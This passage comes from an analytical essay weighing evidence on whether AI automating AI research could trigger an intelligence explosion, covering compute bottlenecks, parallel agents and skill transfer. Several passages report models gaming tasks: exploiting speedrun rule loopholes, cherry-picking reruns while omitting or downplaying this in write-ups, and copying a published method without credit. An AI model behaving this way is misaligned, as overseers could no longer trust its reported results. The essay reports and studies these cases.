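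Capability returns take more steps to estimate because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He then uses the times people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. In this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

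Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals extend well below it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli says that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and modest changes move the central estimate across the threshold. His efficiency figure gives half its weight to the study of falling prices, the only one that measures the cost of running models. Using that study alone would make the efficiency returns 1.36, while counting experiment compute as part of research effort would make them 0.80. In his model, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

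His more reliable finding is that the condition on efficiency returns is harder to meet, since they were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. In this model, the more likely obstacle is that AI researchers don't get cheaper to run quickly enough, whereas much of the public argument is about whether AI can do the difficult parts of research. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

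The capability estimate has weaknesses too. It depends on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such tests greatly exaggerate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. A constant exaggeration, even a large one, would not change the result, because the calculation uses only the growth rate. But Naam also finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. At Tadepalli's central values, the capability condition holds if the horizon doubles at least once every 15 months or so, which leaves considerable room for error.

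Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His results are therefore about whether AI labour could sustain an explosion if experiments did not limit it. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient.

Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is compatible with the loop strength of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The lower figure is an estimate for the present, while AI still does only part of the research, and Tadepalli's is for what the loop would become if the same trends continued until AI did nearly all of it. The loop could therefore be below 1 today and still pass 1 later.

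### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three main kinds of data: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing; how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research; and how much of the research AI does. To measure the last, a company could report the share of its technical advances that AI produced.

Their more detailed requests are for data that would fill gaps in the calculation. Knowing the training compute of models released since 2024 would improve estimates of efficiency. Separate counts of researchers and engineers would show how fast research labour is growing. A company could also publish its total research spending, adjusted for changes in chip prices and wages, since ordinary inflation figures are no use here.

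The most useful evidence would come from experiments. A company could randomly give some researchers a more capable model than others and compare what they achieve, which would directly measure the value of an extra ECI point. It could also vary each team's staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI workers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

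OpenAI has started publishing detailed figures on how well its models do real research tasks, and Naam thinks Google is beginning to follow. He criticises Anthropic for making METR remove the most compelling evidence from its November report. METR wrote that the removed material included most of the evidence it had found most informative.

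## Whether many agents and limited compute can speed up research

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends partly on how much research effort a company gains by running more AI researchers. A thousand times as many agents could bring far less than a thousand times as much progress, because some steps have to happen in order, agents may repeat one another's work, and they all need chips to test their ideas.

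### Amdahl's law

Lambert bases his doubts about large numbers of agents partly on Amdahl's law. Suppose n workers can divide a share p of a job among themselves, while the rest takes as long as before. Together they finish the job faster by a factor of:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

| Number of agents | Speedup if p = 0.9 | Speedup if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 50 times |
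| 10,000 | just under 10 times | 99 times |

The speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 0.9. A company with 100 agents is already close to that limit, so another 9,900 hardly help. Raising p to 0.99 helps far more, because it lifts the limit to 100.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same formula to science in general. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes the bottlenecks stay as they are.

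People disagree about that assumption. If AI halves the remaining share every year, the limit doubles every year, and research can keep speeding up as long as the number of agents keeps pace.

Part of the remaining share is work that only people can do, such as judging whether a puzzling result matters. That part shrinks as models improve. But some steps also have to wait for others. For example, even a more capable agent can't test a model before its training run has finished.

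Amdahl's law is also probably too strict for research, because it assumes that doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another. Tadepalli's formula gives the same limit when σ is zero, which is a twofold speedup if AI can do half the tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of σ, the limit is about sixfold. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) likewise treats the strength of the bottlenecks separately from the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

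### Why similar agents repeat one another

Adding a second identical factory doubles car production, but adding a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first produces nothing new. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues from this difference that economists' models of automated research are incomplete.

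Suppose a problem has 100 promising ideas, and each agent picks one at random without knowing what the others chose. On average, ten agents try about 9.6 different ideas, and 100 agents try about 63. A thousand agents will almost certainly cover all 100, but at least 900 of their attempts will be repeats.

Copies of one model would probably do worse, because they tend to choose the same ideas. If half of the 100 agents pick the same idea, the group tries only about 40 different ideas. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

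Agents can avoid much of this repetition by keeping a shared record of what they have tried. Trammell thinks they may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs. Developers could also eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. But agents that communicate can also learn to cheat from one another.

Economists' models allow for duplicated effort, through λ, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage. If λ is 0.5, having 10,000 times as many researchers makes progress 100 times as fast, and having a trillion times as many makes it a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

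He proposes that a field can use only so many researchers at once, and that better tools for dividing and combining work, which he calls "parallelization technology", raise this limit. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is his example. If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, Eth and Davidson's test still applies. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, there is no explosion, although automation may still raise the growth rate.

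Trammell expects automated research to bring an explosion anyway, but says this parameter has "barely been studied". The models used to estimate r can't settle the matter, because they assume that the limit doesn't exist.

Adding agents may also help little even if they never repeat one another's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an "apple-picking" model to explain why agents run out of improvements quickly. In this model, improvements hang at different heights and an AI can reach only so high. Extra agents find the reachable improvements sooner, but only a more capable AI can reach the higher ones.

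### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In March, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that directing 10,000 AI workers at one problem would be nearly impossible. In September, OpenAI used about that many to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff first set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.

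Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, while others looked for a breakdown. Staff encouraged the groups to take different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

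Lambert's claim was wrong if taken literally. The result also weakens his argument that people can't think of enough tasks for so many agents. Staff wrote prompts for whole groups, and the agents then coordinated with one another. But people still chose the problems, noticed which one looked promising and decided where to send the agents, much as Lambert expects research leaders to keep doing.

His more important claim is that extra agents soon add very little, and the result doesn't test it. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of agent time, but OpenAI did not report how long a smaller group would have needed. If 1,000 agents would have taken 880 hours, the other 9,000 were fully useful, but if 1,000 would have taken 100 hours, the other 9,000 contributed almost nothing. The earlier result from 100 agents can't serve as the comparison, because it concerned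 a different problem and OpenAI switched to a better version of the model during the effort.

Proofs also suit large groups of agents unusually well. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and a computer can check the proof. GPT-6 Astra needed only 17 more hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and verify it.

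Suppose 10,000 agents each propose a direction for AI research. Ten of the proposals may be excellent, but no program can pick them out. Someone has to judge the proposals or test them on small models and then on larger ones, and testing requires chips.

### How much research depends on experiments

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that the companies never release. Shares of spending also differ from shares of calculations performed, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

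The figures show that companies value experiments, but not what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while experiment compute stayed the same. That depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli's σ is the same kind of quantity, but it measures substitution between tasks.

If σ is 1 or more, research effort can grow without limit as labour grows. If it is below 1, compute sets a ceiling. When labour and compute start with equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level:

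| σ between labour and compute | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would still take about 12 days, so a compute bottleneck could exist but take effect too late to prevent a very fast takeoff.

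The formula is also a guess about conditions nobody has observed. It applies to adding compute as well as adding researchers, so it implies that unlimited chips would make today's human researchers at most 32 times as productive. It may be accurate for small changes but badly wrong for a thousandfold change.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing, a company should use more computing per researcher. If a 1% rise in that relative price leads it to use 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2.

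Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each for one company in one year. At that value, labour can replace compute, and an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

They also tried counting experiments instead of computing power. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the final training run. Final runs grew so quickly that experiments of that size became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper.

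This way of counting gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, because they help experiments and final runs equally. A company that uses the gains to train a more capable model can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. It could run more if it held the capability of its best model fixed for a while.

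When σ is below 1, endless acceleration requires β to be negative, which means research gets easier as AI advances. But then human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed from a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending that it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year imply that the final runs cost about a ninth as much as everything else.

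Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect σ. But a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, at any company. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

The estimate based on computing power has better data, but it is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, yet 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it would cap research effort at roughly 300 times the starting level. Adjusting for the size of training runs also changed the answer, which should not have happened if computing power were the right thing to count.

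Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, which nobody has established.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case in which σ is exactly 1. Research effort then has no ceiling, but it responds weakly to labour if compute has the larger weight. If that weight is two thirds, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, between 1.2 and 1.9, are well below 3.

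Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the debate needs experiments rather than more analysis of old data. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, running studies at several scales, and measuring how much software progress really comes from better data.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

People who doubt that compute is a bottleneck reply that a good researcher learns more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu accept that extra labour can go into choosing and designing experiments more carefully, or into small trials that improve the large ones.

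Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But deciding on a good next step is easier than choosing a research programme, and the comparison doesn't show how much compute the better decisions would save.

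Choosing experiments better can save only so much compute. If one experiment in ten succeeds, someone with perfect judgement would need one experiment for each success instead of ten, a tenfold saving. To save more than that, researchers would have to make the experiments smaller.

If an experiment can predict the result of a frontier-scale one using a thousandth of the compute, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed advantage like this does not change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

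Chan and colleagues think it is plausible that many AI agents could speed up research with limited compute, because researchers already extrapolate from very small runs and could learn to do it better. AI systems could also favour methods that need less compute, or find some improvements without experiments. However, small tests may miss methods that bring large gains only at frontier scale, and such methods account for much of the past growth in efficiency. Chan and colleagues give a good reason to expect AI to get more research out of a fixed supply of chips, but nobody has measured how much more.

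### Steps that take calendar time

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for some results because, as Trammell points out, a training run consists partly of calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to get through each sequence of dependent calculations sooner.

A company can save some time by running experiments before it knows whether it will need them. Suppose a project takes 20 experiments of one week each, and each result determines which of three experiments should come next. Running them one at a time takes 20 weeks. If the company runs each experiment alongside all three that might follow it, the project takes ten weeks and 40 experiments. Running every experiment that might be needed for five steps at once cuts the time to four weeks but takes 484 experiments, and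 finishing in a single week would take more than 1.7 billion. Agents can help a company work ahead like this, but each further saving in time takes far more compute.

The longest wait is usually for a new model. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and Epoch AI estimated that their length had grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020. It expected the trend to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

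Davidson expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Using a spreadsheet model in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he estimated that retraining would make an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Unless he used very extreme values, the explosion lasted more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven months in the 30-day case.

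The 100-day case is closer to current practice. According to Forethought, an explosion in under ten months becomes much more plausible if companies have already cut their training runs to a month or less by the time AI does all the research. Such cuts would reverse the trend Epoch AI found, although companies would have a stronger reason to shorten runs once AI was improving quickly.

Davidson's model leaves out improvements that don't require a new training run, such as better post-training or a way to run the same model with less compute. These could make an explosion much faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can achieve, and Ord expects them to run out unless the underlying model also improves. The time retraining takes is therefore a better argument against an explosion within weeks than against one over a year or two.

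### Adding agents without adding chips

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find as research goes on. If every group also had the same experiment compute, the test would show how much extra agents can achieve without more of it.

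If Lambert is right, output will level off early as agents are added, and better models will change this little. If the loop can sustain itself on existing hardware, each new generation of models should let output keep rising up to a much larger number of agents. Researchers could then give the largest groups more chips. A sharp rise in output would mean that too little compute for experiments had been limiting the agents, while little change would suggest duplicated work or poor coordination.

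Training NanoGPT takes little compute, so agents might do well on it and still run short of compute at the frontier. Researchers would need to repeat the test with larger models. If the gains from adding agents ended at a smaller number of agents for larger models, that would support Whitfill and Wu's estimate based on near-frontier experiments. If that number stayed about the same for all model sizes, the estimate based on computing power would look more credible.

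## Whether gains on measurable tasks carry over to general ability

AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can score. For example, a computer can time how long NanoGPT takes to train, so an agent that tries to speed up the training soon learns whether a change worked. Lambert's first objection to a runaway loop of self-improvement is that most AI research has no such score.

The strength of that objection depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. If practice on scored tasks also makes models better at choosing questions and interpreting results, AI could eventually do all of AI research. If it doesn't, people will have to keep doing that work, and their pace will limit progress. AI could also become superhuman at AI research while staying mediocre at most other work. Self-improvement could then keep accelerating without producing the general superintelligence that people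 usually associate with an intelligence explosion.

### Hundreds of quick experiments

Karpathy's autoresearch project suits AI about as well as any research could. He let an agent edit the training code of a small language model, train the model for a few minutes after each edit, and keep the change if the result improved. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, and Karpathy had not found them by hand.

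The 20 changes made by Karpathy's agent saved about 0.6% each on average. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024, in 77 steps that saved about 4.4% each on average. They credited AI systems with help on four recent steps. The comparison is rough because the two projects started from different code, but it suggests that Karpathy's agent was refining a design more than rethinking it.

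*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which each model had 100 million tokens to beat the speed record for training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. The newer Claude Fable cut it to 1.828 seconds with a new way of shrinking the data. It also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its work even though the task was scored by time.

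Better models also help people more on such tasks. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot was a small version of the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to run, but on a task with an obvious score.

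*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, an agent gets ten hours and one chip to improve a small pretrained model. It chooses its own data and methods, without starter code or human help. The agent's score is an average over four models and seven benchmarks.

Scores on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449*. By mid-2026, LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* page listed MiniMax M3 at 37.1%. The versions made by human experts scored 51%, so agents had closed about two thirds of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and the human experts.

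The benchmarks cover subjects such as maths, science and coding. They don't measure whether the finished model is a good assistant or has lost abilities that nobody tested. Lambert thinks avoiding such losses is a large part of what makes post-training hard.

### Inventing a training method

In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could make a larger discovery. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model could have seen SDPO, because human researchers had published it too recently and the models had no internet access.

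Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. This works because scores vary by chance. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

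Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

Epoch AI's task also had a numerical score, so the lack of one cannot explain why the models did so much worse on it than in autoresearch. The chip time needed for each attempt may explain more. An agent that gets a result every few minutes can try hundreds of changes and keep the few that work. If a run takes 100 hours of chip time, a budget of 3,000 hours allows only 30 attempts, so the agent has to choose them well.

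The test also sets a high bar, because SDPO is a published success and most human ideas for new training methods fail. One invention is too few to estimate how often models could match human researchers. But the misleading write-ups are a problem even if the bar was too high, because someone has to check every claim before a company can build on it.

### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a score. They gave well-resourced agents the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

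This is a better test than submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers are overworked and inconsistent and outsiders may never learn how many AI papers failed before one was accepted. But two questions are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach.

METR has found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

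Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate loop strength. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of an employer's standard for professional work.

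### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has data on many more real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents were more successful at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March.

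These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Success would rise without better models if researchers learned which tasks suited agents, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Measurability alone doesn't explain this gap, since the speed of serving code is easy to measure, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy can take judgement. Serving code may be hard because it has to work within a large existing system,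 or the tasks may have been longer.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers figures OpenAI published in September, reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once.

AI can speed up research without doing it alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that people and AI can combine their strengths and shorten the wait between trying an idea and learning from it. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents can be very valuable without being able to run a project.

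The title of that post is still an overstatement. If people have to do part of the work, the failures show which part, and that affects how long the acceleration can last.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues model what happens when AI improves only some of the methods that go into building a model. Suppose training requires two processes, and their computing costs add up. A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI does not improve, A₂ is the efficiency of the one it does, and A is overall efficiency:

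1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes cost $50 each and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from $100 to $55 and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A hundredfold improvement lowers the total to $50.50. Even an infinite improvement would leave the $50 cost of the other process, so overall efficiency can never more than double, which is Amdahl's law applied to cost instead of time.

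The feedback weakens long before efficiency gets near that limit, because each further gain in the process that AI improves does less to produce a better AI researcher. At the start, a 1% gain in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the process has improved tenfold, another 1% adds about 0.09%, and after a hundredfold improvement it adds only 0.01%.

Even a very strong loop would soon stop accelerating. Suppose β is 1 and the loop strength would be 4, several times the estimates for today, if AI improved both processes. Cunningham and colleagues' condition then implies that overall progress stops accelerating once AI has made the one process it improves 1.5 times as efficient, which raises overall efficiency by only 20%.

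Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It can also end because there is little room left to improve. If the code for a chip already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

They expect larger gains where checking results takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing new network architectures. OpenAI's figures complicate this prediction, since its agents did poorly at writing code to run models. But agents with a low success rate on individual tasks can still produce large gains if a program can quickly discard their failures.

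If AI starts to improve the other process as well, the $50 floor begins to fall and another spurt can follow. A series of spurts could look very much like continuous acceleration from outside the company. In this model, whether the loop stalls depends on how soon AI learns to do the parts of research it currently does badly.

### Better at AI research, but not at everything

If AI learns to do all of AI research, progress in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the AI's usefulness elsewhere improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the core feedback loop needs only the abilities that help improve AI, which they call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy, don't feed back into it.

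Broad capabilities would lag behind efficiency but would not necessarily slow down. If every 10% rise in efficiency brings a 5% rise in broad capability, broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. It stops accelerating only if the percentage gain from each 10% rise shrinks fast enough as efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues call the rate at which this gain changes a "superelasticity".

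For example, suppose the growth rate of efficiency (A) rises in proportion to A^0.2, while the broad capability added by each 1% gain in efficiency falls in proportion to A^(−0.3). Once efficiency has increased a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but each 1% gain adds only an eighth as much broad capability. Broad capability is therefore growing half as fast as at the start, even though researchers inside the company would experience this period as an explosion.

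The response might shrink like this if models lacked the data to learn other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the division between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. They think an acceleration might cover everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that gains on measurable tasks would not quickly carry over to general ability. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed grants that AI may soon automate AI research, but he thinks that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that in most kinds of work it has nothing to practise on.

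Coding is an exception because the internet is full of actual code, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed's example is Dominion, a board game that players have written about at length. Claude writes fluent strategy advice for it but doesn't play it especially well, because it has learned to produce advice that looks good rather than moves that win.

Reed argues that the common reply, that future models will learn from far less data, does not address cases where the relevant data don't exist. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until a product reaches them. He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because AIs doing research entirely inside a data centre could not tell whether a simulated skill worked in reality. Even in coding, one of the easiest skills to test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the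 solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench.

Liu and colleagues cite evidence that supports part of this argument. When models try to correct their own answers without outside feedback, they can fail or even make the answers worse, whereas reliable information about the errors can help them improve the answers.

Reed's evidence that skills do not carry over is weaker. At Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix a single observed failure, and Reed takes this as a sign that developers have to add abilities one at a time. But building these environments is software work, which AI is getting much faster at. AI could make thousands of them, although it would still need a definition of success for each.

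Reed's argument also applies mainly to AI that improves in isolation. Companies already sell their models to businesses and can learn from how customers use them, if the customers agree to share their data. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive through this kind of deployment, so he is sceptical only about how quickly and secretly it could happen.

### Low scores and slow progress

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most evaluations of RSI use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on those tasks and on open-ended ones. The piece announced their new research organisation in November, and Kapoor was a critic of claims about imminent superintelligence before then.

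Their main evidence is the rejection of two papers from the study by Kirgis and colleagues. This supports the claim that there is a gap, but a single test cannot show that the gap is growing. Researchers would have to repeat the test with newer models to show that, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In his view, these tasks differ from easily checked ones only in degree, because the usual training techniques still work when checking takes longer.

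Redwood Research, a non-profit, collected more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compared the scores that models gave them with those from human experts. Models have improved steadily at this for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. Evaluating arguments well is part of the judgement that sceptics say AI lacks, though coming up with good arguments is a different skill.

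Another benchmark measures research taste. The model being tested designs experiments to improve some result, such as a small model's performance on a task, and scores higher if it reaches a given result with less compute. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. This benchmark is the most relevant of Todd's examples to the feedback loop, because a model with better taste gets more out of a limited supply of chips. But its experiments produce a number, so it does not test whether a model can recognise an important question.

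In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks on a benchmark of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Spending on AI for legal work also roughly tripled during the year, which suggests that at least some of the gains carry over outside the benchmark.

Together, these examples are strong evidence against the claim that AI improves only at maths and coding. They also show that a model may improve a great deal before any of its work is acceptable, so pass-or-fail results like Hong's can mislead. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. A two-year lag in these skills would matter more to a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 than to the question of whether AI will ever do this work.

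The examples do not show what caused the improvement. Todd says AI generalises from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are harder to check, but developers also train models on human ratings and expert-written material. If models improved at law because companies bought legal training data, faster progress in coding would not have produced that improvement. Other fields would need their own data, as Reed expects.

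Todd and Reed disagree most sharply about what would happen next. Todd thinks researchers could discover much more efficient learning algorithms in as little as a year, because finding them is probably a checkable task. Reed doubts that anyone could judge such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Developers could partly test an algorithm by withholding a field they already have good data for, such as law, and measuring how quickly the algorithm learned it. Success across many withheld fields would make Reed's objection much less convincing, though it would not prove that the algorithm worked in fields with no data at all.

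### Training on checkable tasks alone

A developer could directly test whether gains on measurable tasks carry over to other work. It would give several copies of the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning, using only automatically scored maths and coding tasks and keeping everything else the same. Experts would then grade the copies' research proposals, legal work and business plans without knowing which copy produced each one.

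One comparison between a trained and an untrained copy would not be enough to test Reed's claim. The first stretch of training may teach general habits, such as working carefully and checking for mistakes, that help with almost any task. The experts' grades would then rise at first even if Reed were right. The test therefore needs to check whether the grades keep rising as the maths and coding scores continue to improve.

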